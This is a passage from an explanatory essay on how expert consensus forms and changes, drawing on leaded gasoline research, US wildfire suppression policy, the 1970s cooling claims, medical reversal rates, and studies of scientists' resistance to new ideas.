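The two men testified a week apart at Senate hearings in 1966. Kehoe said the air in Cincinnati contained no more lead than in the 1930s, despite the growth in traffic. Needleman points out that the earlier samples had come more often from industrial sites, which could have hidden an increase. A national monitoring network had found that lead in the city's air was rising. Asked whether other doctors agreed that lower levels were harmless, Kehoe replied, "I don't think that many people would be as certain as I am". The Surgeon General had just told the same committee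 that low doses might harm children. By then, at least, there was no firm consensus that leaded gasoline was safe.

Patterson had shown that people's exposure to lead was unnatural. That was a good reason to look for harm, but finding out how much harm there was required studying people.

### When one funder pays for most of the research

According to Needleman, industry funded virtually all lead research for about 50 years, and most of the money went to Kehoe. Such an arrangement can mislead a field even if nobody fakes data. Kehoe defined lead poisoning by its clinical symptoms, so his studies would have classed a child who had lost a few IQ points as healthy, just as Palmer's stain would have missed stomach bacteria even if they were present. Running many such studies doesn't help, because they all share the same flaw.

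An industry that funds research also gains when critics must prove harm, because it can choose not to pay for a study that might find harm and then truthfully say that no such evidence exists. Funding can also affect what researchers tell the public. Nedrelow, in *Using ToxicDocs in the Classroom*, found letters in which Kehoe warned that lead paint endangered children, and concludes that Kehoe mostly kept such warnings private because the maker of the gasoline additive funded his work. This is a history student's reading of some archived letters, but it fits Kehoe's public role.

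Expert committees can have the same problem. The National Academy of Sciences published a report on airborne lead in 1972. None of the committee's members had worked on the subject, and employees of DuPont and Ethyl, which made and sold the additive, helped write the draft. The academy left out Patterson and three other prominent researchers who were worried about lead. The committee found no conclusive evidence that airborne lead below 2 micrograms per cubic metre affected the amount in people's blood. There was reason to consult industry scientists, who knew a lot about the additive, but the committee also needed members who would challenge them. Patterson did serve on the academy's next lead committee, whose 1980 report printed his dissent as a separate chapter.

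In a 1992 letter to Needleman, Patterson also said that he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute after he turned down research money from Ethyl. The timing alone doesn't prove that the events were connected. Needleman and Nriagu admired Patterson, so their accounts of people's motives deserve more caution than their accounts of the measurements. Later models of research communities show that industry can sway a field just by funding researchers who already favor its position.

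### Children's teeth and the falling limits

Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, looked for harm in children who had no symptoms. Lead in blood mostly reflects recent exposure, but teeth store it for years, so he collected baby teeth from schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. In 1979 he and his colleagues compared 58 children whose teeth contained a lot of lead with 100 whose teeth contained little. The children with more lead scored about four points lower on IQ tests, after adjustment for family differences. In the larger sample, teachers reported more distraction and disorganisation among children with more lead in their teeth.

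Critics said Needleman had excluded too many children and had not adjusted properly for confounding. These were reasonable criticisms, since poor families often live in older houses with lead paint, and poverty can lower test scores in other ways. In 1983 an expert panel at the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the study neither supported nor refuted a link, but the agency accepted the result after Needleman reanalysed the data. In 1991 two psychologists hired by the defence in a lawsuit over lead pollution accused him of scientific misconduct. Investigators found errors in the study but no misconduct.

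By then the case against lead no longer depended on Needleman's study. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled data on about 1,300 children from seven cohorts and adjusted for the mother's IQ, her education and the home environment. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL) was associated with a loss of nearly 4 IQ points, and a further rise to 20 with a loss of nearly 2 more. Lead therefore seemed to do the most damage per microgram at levels that experts had once considered safe. The adjustments may not have removed all the confounding, but studies in different populations found similar results, and animal experiments also showed that lead impairs learning.

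US health authorities repeatedly lowered the level of lead in a child's blood that they considered too high:

| Date | Level (µg/dL) |
|---|---|
| 1960s | 60 |
| Early 1970s | 40 |
| 1975 | 30 |
| 1985 | 25 |
| 1991 | 10 |
| 2012 | 5 |
| 2021 | 3.5 |

The reductions up to 1991 mainly reflected evidence of harm at lower doses. The last two figures instead mark the most exposed 2.5% of young children, so they fall as exposure falls, even without new evidence of harm. The 3.5 figure is not meant to be a safe level, and nobody has found one.

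Needleman reports that the average blood lead level of US children fell from 15 µg/dL in 1978 to 3.6 two decades later, as lead came out of gasoline. Lanphear's team found that equal proportional changes in blood lead had about the same effect on IQ. A fall from 15 to 3.6 is proportionally the same as a fall from 10 to 2.4, so if the association is causal, removing the lead raised the average child's IQ by nearly 4 points. The Nation (2000) estimated that 68 million young US children had toxic exposures to lead from gasoline between 1927 and 1987, though that number depends heavily on what level is considered toxic.

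### Putting out every forest fire

In August 1910, fires burned more than 3 million acres along the border between Montana and Idaho. Congress doubled the US Forest Service's budget the next year, according to the National Interagency Fire Center's *The History of Wildland Firefighting*. But for the next 25 years, the agency often saved money by letting fires burn in remote forests that seemed to have little value.

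*The Fire Suppression Policy of the U.S. Forest Service* (Loveridge, 1944) reprints the order that ended this. On 7 May 1935 the agency's chief, Ferdinand Silcox, told crews to attack every fire quickly during dangerous weather. If they couldn't control one in the first work period, they were to aim for ten the next morning, then ten the morning after, and so on. The ten regional foresters and ten research directors had unanimously recommended this policy, which became known as the 10 a.m. rule.

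Supporters of putting out every fire had some evidence. From 1926 to 1930 the agency's Southwestern Region put out all fires as quickly as it could. An average of 6,290 acres burned each year, compared with 18,146 in the previous five years, and the cost of detecting and fighting fires fell slightly, even though the weather was worse. Supporters also argued that fires in low-value forest often spread to valuable forest, and that seasonal workers weren't qualified to decide which fires to leave alone.

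The Southwestern experiment was a decent test of whether fast suppression reduces burning within five years. But the foresters counted every burned acre as a loss and didn't measure how much fuel built up on the unburned acres. They would have needed a longer test to see what happened when those acres eventually caught fire.

### What the trees recorded

A fire that injures a tree without killing it leaves a scar, which researchers can date from the tree's rings. They can work out when fires passed through a forest by matching scars from many trees. In many ponderosa pine forests of the Southwest, fires that burned low to the ground returned every few years or every couple of decades for centuries, then almost stopped in the late 1800s.

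Since the fires stopped decades before 1935, the 10 a.m. rule can't have been the only cause. Livestock had eaten the grass that carried fire from tree to tree. OPB's *Trump administration falls behind on wildfire prevention with risky fire season ahead* (2026) explains that Native Americans had also used controlled burns, which became much rarer after they lost their lands. Suppression then kept fire out for most of another century. Young trees and shrubs filled the gaps, giving flames a path from the ground into the treetops.

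This history does not apply to every forest. In cold, high lodgepole pine forests, including much of Yellowstone, severe fires naturally came a century or more apart, so a few decades of suppression made less difference. Drought and wind are probably better explanations for Yellowstone's huge 1988 fires than timber that should have burned earlier. The Nevada Independent's *Full fire suppression by 10 a.m. Outdated rule returns* quotes the writer Timothy Egan, who blames the timber.

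Suppression can make the average fire more severe even without a build-up of fuel. Suppose 100 fires start in a year, 90 in mild weather and 10 in hot, windy weather. If crews put out 98 of them and the two that escape are both in hot, windy weather, nearly all the land that burns will burn in the worst conditions, even though only a tenth of the fires started in them. Decades of extra fuel make this worse. The Forest Service researcher David Calkin calls the combined problem a paradox, because successful suppression makes the remaining fires harder to stop.

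In the 1960s, researchers who noticed the build-up of fuel began to favor letting some remote fires burn. The National Park Service changed its policy in 1968, and the Forest Service began to move away from the 10 a.m. rule in 1971. But practice changed less than opinion did. Bobbie Scopa, a firefighter for 45 years, told The Salt Lake Tribune (*The Trump administration upended how we fight wildfires*, 2026) that the Forest Service still extinguishes more than 95% of the fires on its land. Scopa attributed this to blame, telling The Nevada Independent that officials who let a fire burn are held responsible for "every bad thing that can happen" afterwards. Hardly anyone blames officials when a fire burns hotter because their predecessors put out the last one.

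### Full suppression in 2025 and 2026

After fires devastated parts of Los Angeles in January 2025, the federal government moved back towards suppression. That year, the Forest Service's chief, Tom Schultz, called for suppressing fires "as swiftly as possible" (Wyoming Public Media, 2025). In April 2026 the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, ordered a presumption of "full suppression" for every fire on the department's land, according to *Burgum's wildfire mandate* (Richards, 2026). In the U.S. Forest Service's *Chiefs 2026 Fire Letter of Intent* (2026), Schultz applied the same strategy to every unplanned fire in the national forests, but he also called fire "a natural and necessary part of our landscapes". The government has therefore reversed its earlier advice without rejecting the ecology behind it.

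Outdoor News' *Trump administration seeks to stomp out all fires quickly, reviving discredited policy* (2026) compares this to the 10 a.m. rule. Schultz told The Salt Lake Tribune that the agency had not revived the rule, because it hadn't set a deadline and crews could fight a fire indirectly, from safer ground. The missing deadline is a real difference, but the flexibility is not new, because the 1935 order also let crews in less valuable forest fall back to lines that were easier to hold.

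There are good reasons to suppress fires aggressively in a summer like 2026. The West was in severe drought, crews were scarce, and a fire that managers allow to burn can escape and reach houses. Schultz also points out in the letter that the area burned in 2025 was nearly half the ten-year average, despite the most fires since 2016. But that is one year's result, and like the Southwestern experiment, it doesn't measure how fuel changes over decades.

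If managers put out nearly every wildfire, they need to remove the fuel some other way, such as by thinning trees or lighting planned fires in safer weather. Yet OPB's *New burn bans and Trump's battle with immigration and DEI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Forest Service carried out planned burns on only about half as many acres as in either 2023 or 2024. The agency says this was mostly because its staff were busy fighting fires and conditions in the Southeast were unsuitable. That is plausible, but it also shows how fighting fires can take staff away from work that would make later fires easier to control. Putting out every fire in a dangerous summer is consistent with what ecologists have learned since 1935, but doing so every year while burning less in the safer months would repeat the earlier mistake.

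### Did climate scientists predict an ice age?

Scientists in the 1970s had reasons to discuss cooling. Average temperatures had fallen since the 1940s, mainly in the Northern Hemisphere. Industry was emitting carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and aerosols, tiny particles that can cool it by reflecting sunlight. Researchers did not yet know which effect would be larger. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that four times as much aerosol might trigger an ice age. Critics soon found flaws in the calculation, and later work showed it had overestimated the cooling and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide.

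To find out what most scientists thought, Peterson and colleagues searched the archives of the American Meteorological Society, *Nature* and the journal library JSTOR for papers published from 1965 to 1979. They also followed references in those papers and in histories of the field. They included only work relevant to climate over the coming decades or century, which excluded predictions of an ice age thousands of years away. If scientists had agreed that cooling was imminent, the search should have found many papers predicting it and almost none predicting warming.

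| Papers pointing to | Number | Citations up to 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 7 | 325 |
| Neither, or no clear answer | 20 | 424 |
| Warming | 44 | 2,043 |

Only about 10% of the papers pointed to cooling, and they received about 12% of the citations. Rasool and Schneider's paper received 144 of those 325 citations. Some of those citations came from critics, so 12% probably overstates the support for cooling.

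The survey has weaknesses. Because the team added papers by following references, nobody can reproduce it exactly with a database search. The team also had to classify papers that made no forecast. A paper on how much carbon dioxide would warm the Earth counted as warming, and one on how much aerosols would cool it counted as cooling. But these choices would have to be badly wrong to change the result. Even if all 20 neutral papers belonged in the cooling group, warming papers would still outnumber cooling papers 44 to 27.

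The survey does not show a consensus on warming throughout the period either, since only 44 of the 71 papers (62%) predicted it. Scientists were still working out how the different influences added up. In a 1977 survey, 24 leading climatologists collectively leaned towards slight warming. By 1979 a National Research Council panel expected doubling carbon dioxide to warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and its report did not mention an approaching ice age. Experts had moved from uncertainty to broad agreement on warming, without first agreeing on cooling.

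### How the press created a reversal

Severe winters in the early 1970s gave journalists a reason to write about cooling, and some of their articles confused very different timescales. Geologists had recently confirmed that slow changes in the Earth's orbit help to set the timing of ice ages. "Variations in the Earth's Orbit: Pacemaker of the Ice Ages", a major 1976 paper on the subject, predicted that ice would spread over the next several thousand years, but said that its forecast left out human effects. A reader who missed those qualifications could easily think an ice age was about to begin.

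Even the popular articles were often more cautious than people remember. *Newsweek*'s 1975 story "The Cooling World" named four scientists, none of whom made a forecast. *Science Digest* told readers in 1973 to brace themselves for another ice age, then explained that it wouldn't come in their lifetimes. In 1975 the *New York Times* ran one headline about possible cooling and another about a warming trend.

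People who reject current climate science still use the story to argue that experts keep changing their minds, and some have shortened quotations to support it. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted a 1972 report in which the National Science Board said that the present warm period should be ending and leading into the next glacial age. Peterson and colleagues restored the rest of the passage, in which the board placed that glacial age "some 20,000 years from now" and added that human activity might already have set the climate on a different path.

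## How often established medical practices and findings are overturned

Hormone therapy for the heart, avoiding peanuts and laying babies face down are famous pieces of advice because they failed. Such cases alone can't show how often medicine gets things wrong, because a failure rate also has to count the practices and findings that held up. Several teams have estimated this rate, with results ranging from 4% to 56%, partly because they used different denominators.

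### Trials of practices already in use

The largest count of medical reversals is *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (2019), by Herrera-Perez and colleagues. They read 15 years of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and *The Lancet*, and seven years of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and found 3,017 randomised trials of a medical practice. For each trial, they recorded whether doctors already used the practice outside research and whether it did better than the alternative. When an established practice did no better, they looked for a systematic review, which gathers all the trials on a question, and dropped the case if the review contradicted the trial. That left 396 reversals.

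The paper reports this as 13% of all the trials, but 1,373 of them tested new practices, which doctors had not yet adopted and so could not abandon. The share is 24% among the 1,644 trials of established practices.

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) found a higher share of reversals. It covered ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and was not limited to randomised trials. Of 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) found it no better than a lesser treatment, 138 (38%) reaffirmed it, and 79 (22%) were inconclusive. The 2019 paper groups positive and inconclusive trials together, so it's impossible to tell whether the share of practices reaffirmed also changed.

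Other counts cover single specialties. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) covers three cancer journals, and *An Analysis of 5 Years of Randomized Trials in Gastroenterology and Hepatology* covers six journals on the digestive system and liver. In *Cross-sectional evaluation of medical reversals among National Institute of Health guideline practices*, Kacew, Haslam and colleagues (2024) listed 224 new practices that US health agencies had recommended or authorised for COVID-19, and found randomised trials of only 72.

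| Count | Tests of practices in use | Practice no better | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general journal (Prasad and colleagues) | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| COVID-19 recommendations (Kacew and colleagues) | 72 | 25 | 35% |
| Digestive and liver journals (*An Analysis of 5 Years of Randomized Trials in Gastroenterology and Hepatology*) | 212 | 52 | 25% |
| Three general journals (*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*) | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
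| Cancer journals (Haslam and colleagues) | 495 | 64 | 13% |

Vinay Prasad worked on at least four of these five counts, and they use similar definitions, so they are not independent checks on one another. Kacew and colleagues call their 35% broadly consistent with the earlier work, but the results range from 13% to 40%, so most figures would be consistent with them.

Haslam and colleagues also describe their 64 reversals as 4% of all 1,542 cancer trials, and take this to suggest that most cancer practices in use have evidence behind them. The 4% figure doesn't support that conclusion, because two thirds of the trials tested new practices and the count leaves out every practice that nobody tested. More usefully, they found that doctors had been using the reversed practices for a median of at least nine years, and one of them for 50.

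### Why these shares are not the chance that a practice fails

Steven Novella points out in Science-Based Medicine that researchers usually test an established practice because somebody doubts it. They don't run trials to find out whether insulin helps people with type 1 diabetes, for example. This selection is the main reason not to apply the 24% or 40% figures to medicine as a whole.

Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices. Of these, 900 have solid support, and 5% of those don't work. The other 100 are disputed, and 40% of those don't work. So 85 practices (45 + 40), or 8.5%, don't work. If researchers test 50 of the disputed practices and 20 of the solid ones, they will find about 21 failures (20 + 1) in 70 trials, or 30%, more than three times the true rate.

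Counts of trials can also underestimate how often practices are wrong, because a bad practice may escape testing when hardly anyone doubts it. No such count would have included the advice to lay babies face down, for example. In the COVID-19 study, 152 of the 224 recommendations were untested, so the number that were wrong could be anywhere from 25 (11%), if all the untested ones worked, to 177 (79%), if none did.

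Funding also affects which practices researchers test. Only 9% of the 396 reversals came from trials funded solely by industry, and 64% came from trials with no industry money. By comparison, industry funded 35% to 49% of the trials in the main US registry over roughly the same period. A company has little reason to pay for a trial that might show its best-selling product doesn't work, so the counts may leave out some expensive treatments that don't work.

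The effect of journals on the counts is harder to judge. Novella suggests that leading journals may favor reversals, but the 2019 paper's peer reviewers thought that publication bias tends to keep them hidden. Haslam and colleagues give the example of olaratumab, a drug for sarcoma, a type of cancer. US regulators approved it in 2016 on the basis of a small randomised trial. A larger trial found in 2019 that it did not help patients live longer, and the manufacturer withdrew it. The drug isn't among the 64 reversals because the larger trial had not yet appeared in full in a journal.

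The number of reversals also depends on how researchers classify each trial. The 2019 count included practices not in widespread use. The reviewers asked whether this was too permissive, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues conceded that use might range from occasional to nearly universal. When a trial compared two established treatments, the more expensive one had to do better to count as a success, so a treatment could be listed as a reversal for being only as good as a cheaper one.

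### When a failed trial does not show failure

A trial counted as negative in the 2019 study if it missed its main goal, even if it was too small or too short to rule out a worthwhile benefit. The examples in the paper differ widely in this respect:

- In Ghana, 24.5 of every 1,000 newborns given vitamin A died in infancy, compared with 21.8 of every 1,000 given a placebo. The relative risk was 1.12 (0.95–1.33). With nearly 23,000 babies in the trial, the interval leaves room for at most a 5% reduction in deaths.
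- In a trial of about 161,000 women, annual mammograms from around age 40 were associated with a relative risk of 0.83 (0.66–1.04) for death from breast cancer. The result is compatible with anything from a third fewer deaths to 4% more.
- In a trial of zopiclone, a sleeping pill, 16 patients took the drug and 12 took a placebo. So few patients could reveal only a very large benefit.

All three appear as reversals. The vitamin A trial is good evidence that the practice doesn't prevent deaths. The mammogram trial mainly shows that the benefit was uncertain, with a best estimate of a 17% reduction, so it doesn't show that screening fails to save lives. There may still be good reasons not to screen women in their forties, such as the harm from treating cancers that would never have caused trouble.

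Chance alone could produce many such failures. Researchers often design a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit they expect. If all 1,644 established practices worked as well as expected, and each was tested in one such trial, about 330 trials would still miss the benefit. Some of the practices surely didn't work, but a single negative trial is not enough to conclude that a practice is ineffective.

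Herrera-Perez and colleagues knew this, so they looked for systematic reviews. Reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive on another 109. The remaining 78 had no review. Counting only the confirmed cases lowers the share of established practices that were overturned from 24% to 13%. This check isn't fully independent, because a review had to include the original trial to count as confirmation, and one large trial can dominate a review.

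The researchers who made the 2013 count said that the reversals "at the very least, call these practices into question", according to Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic* (2013). That is fair, because a treatment's popularity among doctors is weak evidence that it works when researchers doubt it enough to run a trial.

Novella argues that the ideal reversal rate is above zero, since doctors who waited for certainty would withhold some useful treatments, and suggests a figure in the single digits. The principle is right, but these counts can't show whether medicine meets such a target, because researchers could raise the rate just by choosing more doubtful practices to test.

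### What became of influential studies

Another approach is to start with a set of findings and check whether later research supported them. Ioannidis (2005) did this in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*. He found 49 studies of treatment or prevention from 1990 to 2003 that had been cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 45 claimed that the intervention worked, and he compared each of the 45 with later studies that were larger or better controlled.

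| What later research found | Non-randomised studies | Randomised trials |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit | 4 | 3 |
| A smaller, shorter or more limited benefit | 1 | 6 |
| A similar benefit | 1 | 19 |
| No comparable later research | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 6 | 39 |

Later research contradicted 7 of the 45 claims (16%), or 7 of the 34 that anyone had retested (21%). Five of the six non-randomised studies were either contradicted or found to have overstated the effect, compared with nine of the 39 randomised trials. But six studies is a very small sample, and they don't all concern different treatments. Two reported that vitamin E protected the heart, and another reported the same of hormone therapy. The seven contradicted claims involve only four treatments.

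The trials whose results were later contradicted or found to be exaggerated were smaller, with a median of 624 participants compared with 2,165 for the rest. In one trial of 200 patients, an antibody seemed to nearly halve deaths from a severe bacterial infection, but a later trial of 2,199 patients found that it didn't improve survival. Small trials are prone to exaggerated results because they reach statistical significance only when the apparent effect is large, and some of those large effects are due to chance.

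By the time Ioannidis checked, later research had contradicted or weakened the findings of 8 of the 23 trials from 1990 to 1995, but only 1 of the 16 newer ones. The newer trials may have been better, or researchers may not have had time to repeat them, so more findings may have been contradicted or weakened since.

Research that doctors use every day may be more stable. In *Evidence reversals in primary care research*, Ruchon, Grad and colleagues followed 408 trials from the early 2000s that an alerting service had selected for family doctors because they were well designed and measured outcomes that matter to patients. By 2019, later evidence had reversed 35 of them (9%). In 17 of these, a treatment that had seemed no better than the alternative turned out to be better. For example, a 2003 trial found that a steroid did little for children's sore throats, but a later review of eight trials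 found that steroids relieved pain about six hours sooner. Only 18 of the 408 trials (4%) had supported a treatment that later evidence rejected.

That 9% is probably too low, because Ruchon and colleagues counted a trial as stable if nobody had studied the question again. *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery* describes a review of intensive care, which found that researchers had tried to reproduce the original result for only 66 of 158 practices. Of those attempts, 56% gave a different answer. Counting the untested practices as stable would lower that figure to about 23%.

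A reversal can also happen without the original study being wrong. Ruchon and colleagues describe how doctors long recommended aspirin to prevent first heart attacks. As fewer people smoked and the risk of heart disease fell, aspirin had less to prevent but still caused bleeding. Newer trials suggest the harm outweighs the benefit, although the older trials may have been right about the patients they studied.

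### The half-life of truth

In *Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (2002), Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues collected 474 conclusions about hepatitis and cirrhosis from studies published between 1945 and 1999. Six liver specialists judged each conclusion without knowing who had reached it, when, or by what method. They considered 60% still true, 19% obsolete and 21% false. From these judgements, Poynard and colleagues calculated that the half-life of truth was 45 years.

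Clough concluded in the editorial *Keeping up with medical 'truth'* that medical truth has a short life expectancy. But the half-life counts obsolete conclusions as failures, and nearly half of the failures were obsolete rather than false. A finding that a drug works can become obsolete when a better drug replaces the old one, which is progress rather than a reversal. Knowing that a drug failed is just as useful after a better one appears, which may explain why, among the randomised trials, an estimated 68% of negative conclusions would survive for 50 years, compared with 14% of positive ones.

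The 45-year half-life is also a poor forecast. For *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (2010), Poynard, Thabut and colleagues asked specialists in 2009 to update the earlier verdicts. At a steady rate of failure with that half-life, about 37 of the 285 conclusions previously judged true should have failed in the nine years between the two assessments, but only three did. Revising earlier verdicts instead of starting again probably discouraged the specialists from making changes, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

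Unlike Ioannidis, Poynard and colleagues found no advantage for randomised trials. They estimated that 85% of conclusions from randomised trials survived for 20 years, compared with 87% from non-randomised studies. The two results may be compatible. Many of the liver studies concerned diagnosis or the nature of the disease, which researchers can often study well without a trial, while Ioannidis looked only at whether treatments worked. Ioannidis also suggests that researchers are quicker to challenge famous non-randomised studies than obscure ones.

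Meta-analyses had the lowest 20-year survival, at 57%. However, all of them dated from 1980 or later, so hardly any could have been 20 years old when the specialists first judged them.

### How long recommendations last

Official recommendations are closer to what most people mean by expert opinion. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) compared 619 of the strongest recommendations from 11 US cardiology guidelines with the next editions. The new editions kept 80%, weakened or reversed 9%, and left out 11%. Experts may not have rejected the recommendations that were left out.

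Recommendations based on stronger evidence were more likely to last. The new editions kept 90.5% of recommendations supported by several randomised trials, 81.0% of those based on one trial or on observational studies, and 73.7% of those based on expert opinion. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the new editions weakened or reversed only 3.8% of those supported by several trials. After Neuman and colleagues adjusted for differences between guidelines, recommendations based on opinion and those based on one trial or observational studies had similar odds of being dropped or weakened, in both cases more than three times the odds for recommendations based on several trials.

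These figures measure whether committees changed their minds, but don't show whether they were right. Health Data Management's *Trials-Based Cardiac Best Practices Stand Test of Time* reports that new studies seldom prompted the downgrades. More often, experts seem to have reinterpreted existing research. Several trials leave less room for reinterpretation, which may be partly why advice based on them lasts.

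Complete reversals of guideline recommendations are rare. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* counts a reversal only if a society recommends against something it used to recommend and offers no new test or treatment in its place. It found 11 reversals across 129 guidelines from 1990 to 2019. Yet the count of trials in the same specialty found 52 medical reversals in five years. Many of those practices may never have been in a guideline, and a committee can drop advice without recommending the opposite.

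Most cardiology recommendations still lack the kind of evidence that held up best over time. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* examined 76 European and US guidelines from 2013 to 2024, with nearly 11,000 recommendations. Only 14% had the highest grade of evidence, while 46% relied on expert opinion. The share with the highest grade hardly changed over that period.

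## How scientists change their minds: evidence from publication records

Counts of overturned practices show how often experts changed their minds, but not why. Two well-known accounts disagree about the reason. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles within a paradigm, a shared framework of theories, methods and model examples. Results that don't fit, which Kuhn called anomalies, build up until some scientists lose confidence in the paradigm. If a rival framework handles the anomalies better, most of the field eventually moves to it.

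The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new truth wins because its opponents "eventually die, and a new generation grows up that is familiar ...", not because it convinces them. This is now called Planck's principle. Kuhn quoted the remark and agreed that some older scientists never give in, but thought that most could be persuaded.

The difference matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a consensus. A claim that has survived decades of testing deserves some confidence if experts change their minds in response to evidence, but if opinion shifts only when experts retire or die, the claim might have lasted just because its supporters were still working.

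### Do older scientists resist new ideas?

In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's principle on 67 British scientists who were working when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. They recorded who had accepted within ten years that species evolve. Age explained less than 10% of the variation, far less than it should have if Planck was right, and the older scientists who accepted evolution did so about as quickly as the younger ones. The sample is small and leans towards people prominent enough to leave a record of their views.

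Other tests have had similar results. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, write that every test has found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower to accept major theories. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, cite plate tectonics, which senior geologists accepted sooner than junior ones, perhaps because they had broader experience or less to lose.

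Newer studies cover millions of papers, but they measure what scientists cite and write about rather than what they believe. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (Packalen and Bhattacharya, 2019) analysed the text of 20 million biomedical papers and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. Working with an experienced researcher also seemed to help. *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative* (Cheng and Weinberg, 2024) found that young scientists' ideas spread best among people close to them, while mid-career scientists' ideas spread best among more distant researchers, because mid-career scientists are better connected.

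*Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022) found that the average age of the papers scientists cite rises by about a month for each year of their careers. After 40 years it has risen from eight years to twelve. This drift towards older work is modest, since about 60% of the papers they cite at that stage are still less than ten years old.

The same team published a larger study in *Science* in 2026. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) quotes James Evans, one of the researchers, as saying that older scientists "actively fight against" new ideas. The evidence is that scientists criticise other people's papers more as they age, especially papers by younger people. But the 2022 version counted as critical any citation that contrasted or compared two pieces of work. For the later version, *Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific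 Innovation*, Cui, Lin and colleagues had people label 20,000 citing sentences, and still counted an acknowledgement of a paper's limitations as critical. Pointing out a weakness in a new claim, as Walter Peterson did with Marshall's ulcer trial, is not the same as refusing to accept it.

### A disputed measure of disruption

The 2026 study also concluded that older scientists write fewer "disruptive" papers, meaning papers that replace established ideas. It measured this with the disruption index:

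D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

A is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only its references. The reasoning is that people will stop citing earlier work if a paper makes it obsolete.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that the index only detects a change in what people cite. If two later papers cite an obscure article alone, one cites it along with its references, and none cite only the references, the article scores (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A famous article gets the same score if 600 later papers cite it alone, 200 cite it along with its references, and 400 cite only the references.

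They also looked at countries the original study had not discussed. By this measure, 57.5% of papers from Iraq are disruptive, compared with 26.9% from China, although scientists in both countries have been publishing for just over five years on average. Iraqi researchers may be citing local papers in place of widely cited foreign ones, or the gap may reflect other citation habits in small, poorly funded research systems. Iraqi papers are very unlikely to overturn established ideas twice as often as Chinese ones.

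This objection is strong enough that the index shouldn't count as evidence about reversals. It also weakens the more optimistic conclusion of Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, that scientists who keep moving between fields are about as disruptive late in their careers as specialists are early in theirs. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) points out that team size and other relevant factors have also changed with publication year, so it re-examines the findings about ageing by comparing papers only with others from the same year and field.

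### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Azoulay and colleagues tested a different version of Planck's principle by asking whether an eminent scientist's death changes who works in the field. They did not try to measure whether anyone changed their mind.

"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" identified 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, of whom 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61. For each paper that one of these 452 scientists had led in the five years before death, an algorithm used keywords, titles and abstracts to find other papers on the same topic. Each set of related papers counted as a subfield, which gave 3,076 subfields that had lost an elite scientist.

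The comparison group consisted of 31,142 subfields whose stars were still alive. To find them, the team looked for papers from the same journal and year that had a similar number of authors and citations and were led by a living star of about the same age. Output in the two groups had followed similar trends before the deaths, so the living stars' subfields give a reasonable idea of what would have happened if the other stars had not died.

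After a star scientist died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, total output still rose by about 5%, though that increase could be due to chance.

The additional papers came mainly from people who had not worked in the subfield before, many of them experienced researchers from elsewhere. These papers were also unusually influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise.

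This is good evidence that a dominant scientist can keep others out of a field, but there was little sign that the stars did so deliberately. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on a National Institutes of Health panel that judged grant applications, and only three edited journals. Outsiders may simply have preferred not to compete with someone so accomplished. Fields that lost the most highly cited stars attracted more newcomers, which fits this explanation.

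Gatekeeping by the star's colleagues is another possibility. In the subfields of the most prominent stars, papers by outsiders increased by about 14% where few or none of the star's collaborators sat on funding panels, but didn't increase where more of them did. However, the two groups of subfields could differ in other ways, and the second group was small.

Azoulay and colleagues found that newcomers who entered a subfield after its star scientist died mostly worked on its usual topics, but drew on different and more recent research. They emphasise that the newcomers' papers did not necessarily contradict what the field already believed, so the study doesn't show that fields were wrong while their stars were alive.

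### Deep learning

A field can also open up to new ideas while its leaders are still active. Bao and colleagues studied the rise of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers to learn from data. Such networks had existed for decades, but most machine learning researchers thought the method needed too much computing power and lacked a satisfying theory. Graphics processors later provided the computing power. In 2012 a network called AlexNet made far fewer errors than its rivals on a standard test of image recognition, and many researchers began to switch to deep learning.

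Bao and colleagues followed more than 5,000 scientists who had published at leading machine learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet. Those who had been successful or belonged to established teams adapted more slowly to deep learning. Researchers who stuck closely to their earlier topics published more papers, but after the shift their papers had less influence. Past success had become a disadvantage, which gave lower-status researchers an opening while the established scientists were still alive.

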